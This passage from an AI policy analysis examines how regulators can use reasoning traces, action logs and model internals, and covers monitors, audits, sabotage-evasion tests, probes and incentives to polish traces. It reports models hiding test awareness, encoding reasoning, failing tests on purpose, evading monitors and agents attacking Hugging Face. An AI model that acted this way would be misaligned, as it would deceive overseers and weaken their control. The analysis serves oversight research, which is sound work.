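In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Judging forecasters on both produced better forecasts than judging reasoning alone, and better knowledge-sharing than judging accuracy alone.

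These results fit Prat's theoretical finding that watching decisions and watching results work best together. They probably apply more to a developer's staff than to its models, since the experiments studied people who cared what an audience thought of them. The forecasters also received a steady supply of clear results, which AI regulators mostly lack. Outcome accountability should therefore work better for common failures, such as a coding agent deleting files, than for catastrophes that may happen once or never.

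### Which forms of oversight experts expect to weaken

A regulator choosing between these kinds of evidence also has to consider how long each will remain useful. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), and also drew on a literature review and their own analysis. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and identified more than 20 ways this could happen.

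They consider reasoning traces the most informative source for monitoring at present, but one under significant pressure. Watching a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but they don't think it is enough by itself. Models' ability to recognise and adapt to tests already threatens some alignment audits. New kinds of memory could also cause problems. Current systems store memories as text that people can read, but future ones might not.

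UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about several things that affect the choice between traces and outcomes, including whether models will start to do all their reasoning internally, and whether monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. If models did all their reasoning internally, regulators would lose the traces. They might manage without them if action monitoring and safeguards were enough, but would be in serious difficulty otherwise.

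These are expert judgments, and *Loss of Oversight* gives no track record for assessing them. AISI also chose whom to interview. But later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the concern about traces. OpenAI told Axios that it hadn't intended the model to write out less of its reasoning.

Jordan Taylor, giving a personal view on the forum LessWrong, thought that people could usually catch current AI models deliberately doing bad things, for example by reading their traces or because the models admitted it. But Taylor warned that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode today".

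### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that evaluators need a third source of evidence because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. It wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so they can examine a model's internal activations while it works. They could train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the activations, to detect signs that the model recognises a test or is being deceptive.

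Its best example comes from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Methods that read its activations found signs of test awareness that it had not written down in 6.5% of cases. A regulator who relied on the trace alone would have greatly underestimated how often the model might be adjusting its behaviour.

White-box access also lets evaluators intervene in a model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Such interventions let evaluators approximate in the laboratory how a model would behave in real use. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

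The case for better access is strong, but regulators shouldn't treat activations as a lie detector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes may respond to a prompt's format instead of to test awareness. Nobody can independently confirm the finding that a model was silently aware of a test in 6.5% of cases. Taylor and colleagues call such methods a promising backstop but say they aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Apollo Research also runs evaluations for AI companies, so it would benefit from rules that gave evaluators more access.

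Apollo Research argues that training a model to have clean-looking activations is harder than training it to produce clean-looking outputs. That seems plausible, but a developer rewarded when probes find nothing suspicious would have reason to try. The incentive to make reasoning traces look clean would then apply to internal evidence too.

### Matching the evidence to the task

For pre-release approval, the most useful evidence would come from realistic tests whose results an evaluator can check without the trace. The evaluator could then use traces and activations to judge whether the model recognised that it was being tested. An alarming trace should prompt further investigation, but regulators should give little weight to a clean one unless a recent test of monitorability shows that misbehaviour would probably have been visible in the trace.

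Live monitoring has to be fast enough to catch an agent while it is still running. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI review the work of their internal coding agents only after a session ends, although OpenAI's reviews cover about 99.9% of this traffic. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face experiments ran for several days, so a review at the end would have come too late. OpenAI's expanded monitoring since the attack covers tool use as well as traces, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Monitoring both makes sense because a trace can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, and the tool log can reveal actions the agent never wrote about.

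Incident investigators need the fullest record. METR has proposed that companies systematically log cases of AI misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would also need to preserve the model involved. METR couldn't run new tests on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

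Regulators should base penalties mainly on harm and on breaches of clear duties, such as reporting an incident on time, because companies have the most reason to distort whatever evidence penalties depend on. Traces can help show whether a company ignored a warning. But if regulators fined companies just because their models wrote alarming things, companies would have a strong reason to stop the models from writing them. In the Gujarat pollution trial, severe penalties worked because regulators could trust measurements that the factories didn't control.

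| Regulatory task | Reasoning traces | Actions, results and harms | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | Can reveal harmful plans and test awareness. A developer can train alarming text away or release the version with the cleanest traces. | Can show how often a model misbehaves under test conditions. A model may recognise the test, or a developer may train for it. | Can suggest test awareness that the trace omits. A developer can train the model until probes detect nothing. |
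| Live monitoring | Can give warning before an agent acts. A model may leave out its plan or act without written reasoning. | Can catch obviously harmful commands and unusual data transfers. An agent may fake its log or divide the harm into innocent-looking steps. | Can provide an additional alarm. Training against the probe can make it unreliable. |
| Incident investigation | Can help explain motives and expose flawed tests. A company can keep few traces or hand over a favourable selection. | Can establish what happened and who suffered harm. An agent or a company can alter or delete logs. | Can let investigators test explanations on the same model. A company can withdraw the model or restrict access to it. |
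| Penalties | Can help show whether a company had warning. A company can avoid looking for problems or store less text. | Can establish the harm and any breach of duty. A company can underreport incidents, blame users or inflate the number of safe tasks. | Can add little while the methods remain immature. A company can choose the analysis that suits its case. |

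## Ways to use traces without rewarding a clean look

A regulator can keep using traces for approval, monitoring and investigation only if developers don't learn to polish them. Most proposals either change what institutions reward, which breaks link A, or keep outside judgements from reaching training, which breaks link B. Link C is harder to break directly because nobody can choose how a model responds to pressure to write clean-looking traces. Bakker and Anwar's extra stage of training may repair some of the damage, though.

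### Keeping audit findings out of training

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant canaries in their tests, which are distinctive pieces of text that appear nowhere else. A model that can reproduce a canary has probably trained on the test.

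That promise doesn't cover a company's own graders, which caused the leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI. In its commentary on the Anthropic leaks, Redwood Research suggested two checks. For the simpler one, somebody reads a random sample of the exact inputs to the graders and looks for reasoning text that shouldn't be there. Redwood thought that 100 samples would probably have exposed the leak in Claude Mythos Preview. The arithmetic supports this, but the check weakens quickly as leaks get smaller:

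| Leak | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first leak | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | Over 30,000 |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every leak, so someone must first tell the reader that traces don't belong there. Redwood also suggested focusing some of the sampling on the end of training, where even a tiny leak can matter.

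The other check is to alter only the trace in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. A company could automate this, and it would help settle the argument over whether the Mythos leak had any effect.

Weak effects are hard to detect this way because an AI grader doesn't always give the same transcript the same score. If repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a tester would need about 1,600 pairs of transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points. Redwood Research describes a possible case in which seeing the trace moves the score by one point only 1% of the time. Detecting that would take about 160,000 pairs, though even pressure that weak could matter in a large training run.

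Random alterations would also miss a grader whose scores change only when a trace contains a rare statement, such as a model writing that it wants power. To detect this, a tester would have to insert the statement into ordinary traces and compare the scores with and without it.

These checks take only a couple of person-weeks to set up. But a developer could pass them and still get cleaner traces by filtering its training data or choosing among checkpoints. The checks also wouldn't stop spillover from training on answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two ways to reduce that spillover, which a developer could combine with the checks.

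Outsiders also need to know a company's intentions to tell whether it trains on the chain of thought by accident or as a policy. In November 2026, Redwood Research was surprised to notice that Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 seemed to mention in passing that the company does so. Redwood couldn't tell whether this training was intentional.

### Scoring what a monitor can catch

An institution can avoid rewarding clean traces by measuring how much known misbehaviour a monitor catches, rather than how many bad thoughts it finds. Suppose two developers each let auditors examine 10,000 runs. Developer A discloses 40 traces in which its model planned and then did something it shouldn't have, while Developer B discloses none. A rule that rewards clean traces would pass Developer B and fail Developer A.

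A detectability rule requires another test. The auditors collect 100 runs from each model in which they know, without relying on the trace, that the model misbehaved. They then count how many of those runs a monitor flags. Assume that the monitor raises no false alarms and works as well in ordinary use as in the test. It catches 80 of A's 100 runs, so A's 40 disclosed traces suggest about 50 misbehaving runs in total, of which the monitor missed about 10. B's empty record could mean very different things:

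| | Developer A | B, if its traces hide misbehaviour | B, if its traces are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed bad traces | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Known misbehaviour that the monitor catches | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Plausible number of misbehaving runs in 10,000 | About 50 | 0 to 58 | 0 or 1 |
| Clean-trace rule | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Detectability rule | Passes | Fails | Passes |

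If the monitor catches only 5% of B's misbehaviour, B's model could misbehave in 58 runs and still have about a 5% chance of producing no flags. The auditors then can't tell whether B's model is much better than A's or slightly worse. If the monitor catches 80%, the absence of flags is good evidence that B's model behaves well.

A passes the detectability rule despite about 50 misbehaving runs, so a regulator would still need a separate requirement for A to fix the behaviour. The 40 disclosed traces would help A find out what to fix. The regulator should also prefer a version of B with informative traces to A.

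Developers could also game the test by training a model to disclose the kinds of misbehaviour that auditors test for but not others. The Frontier Model Forum wants standardised tests that combine clarity, coherence and faithfulness into a score, but a developer could improve the first two without making the trace any more revealing.

Encoded reasoning, in which a model hides one message inside another, is a further problem. *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases* argues in its discussion that existing monitorability scores can't detect it and might rate such a model as monitorable. It also suggests that a low score could be too pessimistic, because a model might invent reasons for many of its answers yet still need to write readable reasoning to cause a catastrophe.

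### A gate that tests whether a model could evade its monitor

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a company deploy a model internally only if the model fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have worked to bring out its full ability. The tasks would be like the secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could examine the model's internals with any method the company uses in practice.

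Testers would run this as a capability test of whether the model could mislead its overseer, regardless of what it would do by default. The model would therefore gain nothing by writing reassuring traces. If training against traces made the model better at hiding sabotage, the company would find the gate harder to pass, and could then improve its monitor or undo that training. This breaks link A without anyone having to decide in advance whether traces or internal evidence will work better.

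Hubinger expects the hardest question to be how much effort testers should put into helping the model evade the monitor. They could start by training the model directly to evade it, and Hubinger expects that current models would still fail. In the long run, Hubinger thinks this would be too strict, and that the effort should reflect how much the company's ordinary training pushes the model towards evasion. Too little effort would make the gate easy to game, perhaps by the model itself. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends some training in such tests because a model might otherwise fail them on purpose.

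The gate also needs a pass mark. A company could call Claude Mythos Preview's 3.8% success rate in SHADE-Arena a failure to evade the monitor, but at that rate, a model that made 1,000 attempts would carry out undetected sabotage about 38 times.

In a reply to Hubinger, another researcher argued that companies would have to apply the gate at the worst possible time, after staff had spent months building a model they badly wanted to use. Any ambiguity about the method would become an argument for deployment. Repeating a training run is extremely expensive, so a company might do a little extra training to "fix" monitorability and then declare the problem solved. The tests would also cover only misbehaviour somebody had thought to look for.

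The critic suggested adding a commitment not to build models that can reason at length without readable text. Hubinger thought it would be easier to remove such a design from the next training run once there was clear evidence of harm. The critic answered that this evidence might take several generations of models to emerge, and by then the company could depend on the design.

The objection about incentives seems strong, though an outside evaluator could reduce the problem by choosing the tasks and judging the results. Even a fairly earned pass would show only what a monitor can catch while it is running. OpenAI's guardrails didn't cover the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a gate would also have to require that the monitor stay on.

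### Confidential access and the choice of auditor

Confidential access removes the accidental form of link A, because auditors can read a developer's traces without exposing the alarming ones to customers and newspapers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a company's training processes, internal records and staff as well as its models. The company could protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on devices it monitors. The test environment should also stop the company from watching the auditors' tests and preparing its models for them.

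The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. The auditor could then report that a monitor catches 80% of known misbehaviour without publishing any alarming sentences from the traces.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and give very rough costs. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors largely take the company's word and couldn't rule out that it had trained its models to write clean-looking traces. An audit at the next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. It could expose cherry-picked test results, but not a long-running effort at concealment. An audit that could detect most concealment might cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues don't think it is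 feasible yet.

They warn that Goodhart's law applies to audits, and they propose keeping the goals general while letting auditors change their methods as AI changes. For example, an audit standard might permanently require that monitors can detect serious sabotage, while auditors replace the sabotage tasks every few months. But they acknowledge that loose standards let companies shop for a lenient auditor, so they want an independent body to check the auditors, possibly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

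Who chooses and pays the auditor matters for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy. They don't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence about which works best, although the Gujarat reform is an encouraging precedent. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing, though independent payment would also limit those organisations' dependence on the companies.

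Illinois lets large AI developers choose their own auditors. Each developer must retain one for an annual check of whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor's pay can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law. But an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year would still have a reason to be lenient.

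The developer also decides what to redact before sending the report to the state, though only for permitted reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly lets a state body see it. A developer could therefore redact a finding about trace training to hide it, and the state might struggle to check whether the redaction was justified.

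Annual audits may also be too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. Internal auditors who report to the board could check more often and see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, but they would be less independent than external auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when a company makes a material change to its system. For audits of traces, a new stage of reinforcement learning might well count as a material change.

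### Protecting developers who report problems

Developer A in the earlier example would have done better under the clean-trace rule if it had never looked for bad traces. A protected reporting scheme would remove that incentive. A developer that promptly reported an alarming trace or a training error wouldn't face a fine or a lower safety score for reporting it, while one that knowingly hid the same problem would face a heavy penalty. This would break link A for the candid developer and weaken link B by giving other developers less reason to clean up their traces.

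Denmark tested this combination in aviation with a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and kept their reports confidential. Controllers who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined, except in cases such as deliberate sabotage, and those who failed to report could be fined. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

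The increase is far too large to reflect a sudden decline in Danish air safety, so most such incidents had presumably gone unreported before. It doesn't show that flying became safer, or whether the protection, the confidentiality or the threat of a fine led to the extra reports. The people reporting were individuals worried about their jobs. An AI company also has to worry about customers and investors, and legal protection wouldn't stop them from reacting if a report became public.

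None of the three American state laws on frontier AI appears to offer companies this kind of protection, though two of them protect individual whistleblowers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of its law. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Contractors and outside evaluators have no such protection. Illinois copied California's whistleblower provisions, but New York's law has no equivalent. An AI whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025 would also protect individuals from retaliation by their employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

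California does penalise some concealment. Developers must report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An alarming trace could be the main evidence of such an incident. Large developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

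The ban on false statements could encourage silence, as a commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected, because a company that avoids a subject can't say anything false about it. The law's required reports limit how much a company can leave out. But a developer that had trained its model to write clean-looking traces could truthfully say that its monitors had found very little, and it isn't clear that a court would call this misleading.

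The penalties may also be too small. SB 53 caps most fines at $1 million per violation, and LawAI notes that the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000, although the whistleblower can also sue. If a company has a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, or 0.02% of $500 million in annual revenue. If disclosure would cost the company more than that in lost business, the fine alone gives it no financial reason to disclose the incident.

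Companies could abuse protected reporting by deliberately training against traces and then reporting it as an accident, or by hiding one serious error among hundreds of trivial ones. A scheme for AI would need limits like Denmark's, with a short deadline for reporting and no protection for deliberate acts. It also shouldn't protect a company from paying for harm its model caused.

### Tracking what new designs do to traces

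Even if institutions stopped rewarding clean traces, new model designs could make traces less informative. In a September 2026 proposal on this problem, Redwood Research asks companies to report opaque serial depth, a measure that Google DeepMind introduced. This is roughly the longest chain of dependent calculations a model can carry out without writing anything readable. A company that didn't want to reveal its architecture could let an outside evaluator interview its employees, who could also alert the evaluator to any false answers.

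The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Outsiders would get a much earlier warning than if companies reported the indicators in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* only at release. A company could also report whether a new design improved the model's performance without written reasoning more than the model's overall ability would predict.

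Redwood Research also wants regular stress tests in which researchers try to get a model to complete a secret task without revealing it in the trace. They would start with a simple instruction, then search for better prompts and finally train the model to evade detection. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would publish a policy explaining how it trades off performance against monitorability and what evidence it would need to accept a new design.

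This proposal wouldn't break any of the three links by itself, but it would make link B easier to investigate by helping outsiders rule out a new design as the reason for less revealing traces.

Opaque serial depth has weaknesses as a target. Agents that share parts of their internal memory could communicate in ways people can't read while adding very little depth. A company could also choose a calculation method that produces a flattering number. To limit this, Redwood wants companies to publish the method and apply it to open-weight models, so outsiders have something to compare the number with.

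### Agreeing to keep reasoning readable

Reporting may not be enough if unreadable reasoning is cheaper. Delaney and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem: every developer might prefer that all developers keep their traces readable, but none wants to be the only one paying for it. If this cost, called the monitorability tax, is low, companies could voluntarily agree to keep traces monitorable. If it is higher, a government could require monitorable traces or refuse to buy models without them. An international agreement could then stop development from moving to a country with looser rules.

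Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building a way to verify compliance now. Without one, a developer could show inspectors a readable model and use a different one internally. Any agreement would also need a detectability test, because developers could easily satisfy a rule that only required plain-language traces by producing text that revealed nothing.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping models' reasoning readable. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, Oscar Delaney reports an informal survey of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that models reasoning without readable text would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level general ability, though the answers varied enormously. Delaney suspected that companies would abandon readable traces if the advantage exceeded about threefold. If both guesses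 are right, a voluntary agreement to keep traces readable would probably fail just when AI systems were becoming most dangerous.

Delaney also worried that preserving readable traces could backfire. If companies held back from more efficient designs for several years and the agreement then collapsed, they could apply all the computing power they had built up to those designs at once. AI capabilities might jump, leaving little time to develop new ways to monitor the systems. But a few more years of readable traces would let researchers study AI systems whose reasoning they could still partly follow, and use those systems for safety research.

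Delaney was undecided but guessed that readable traces were still worth preserving. The danger of a sudden jump to opaque designs depends on how an agreement ends. Companies could relax it in steps, adopting a somewhat more opaque design only after testers had shown that monitors could still catch sabotage. That would make such a jump less likely, but only if no major developer left the agreement early.
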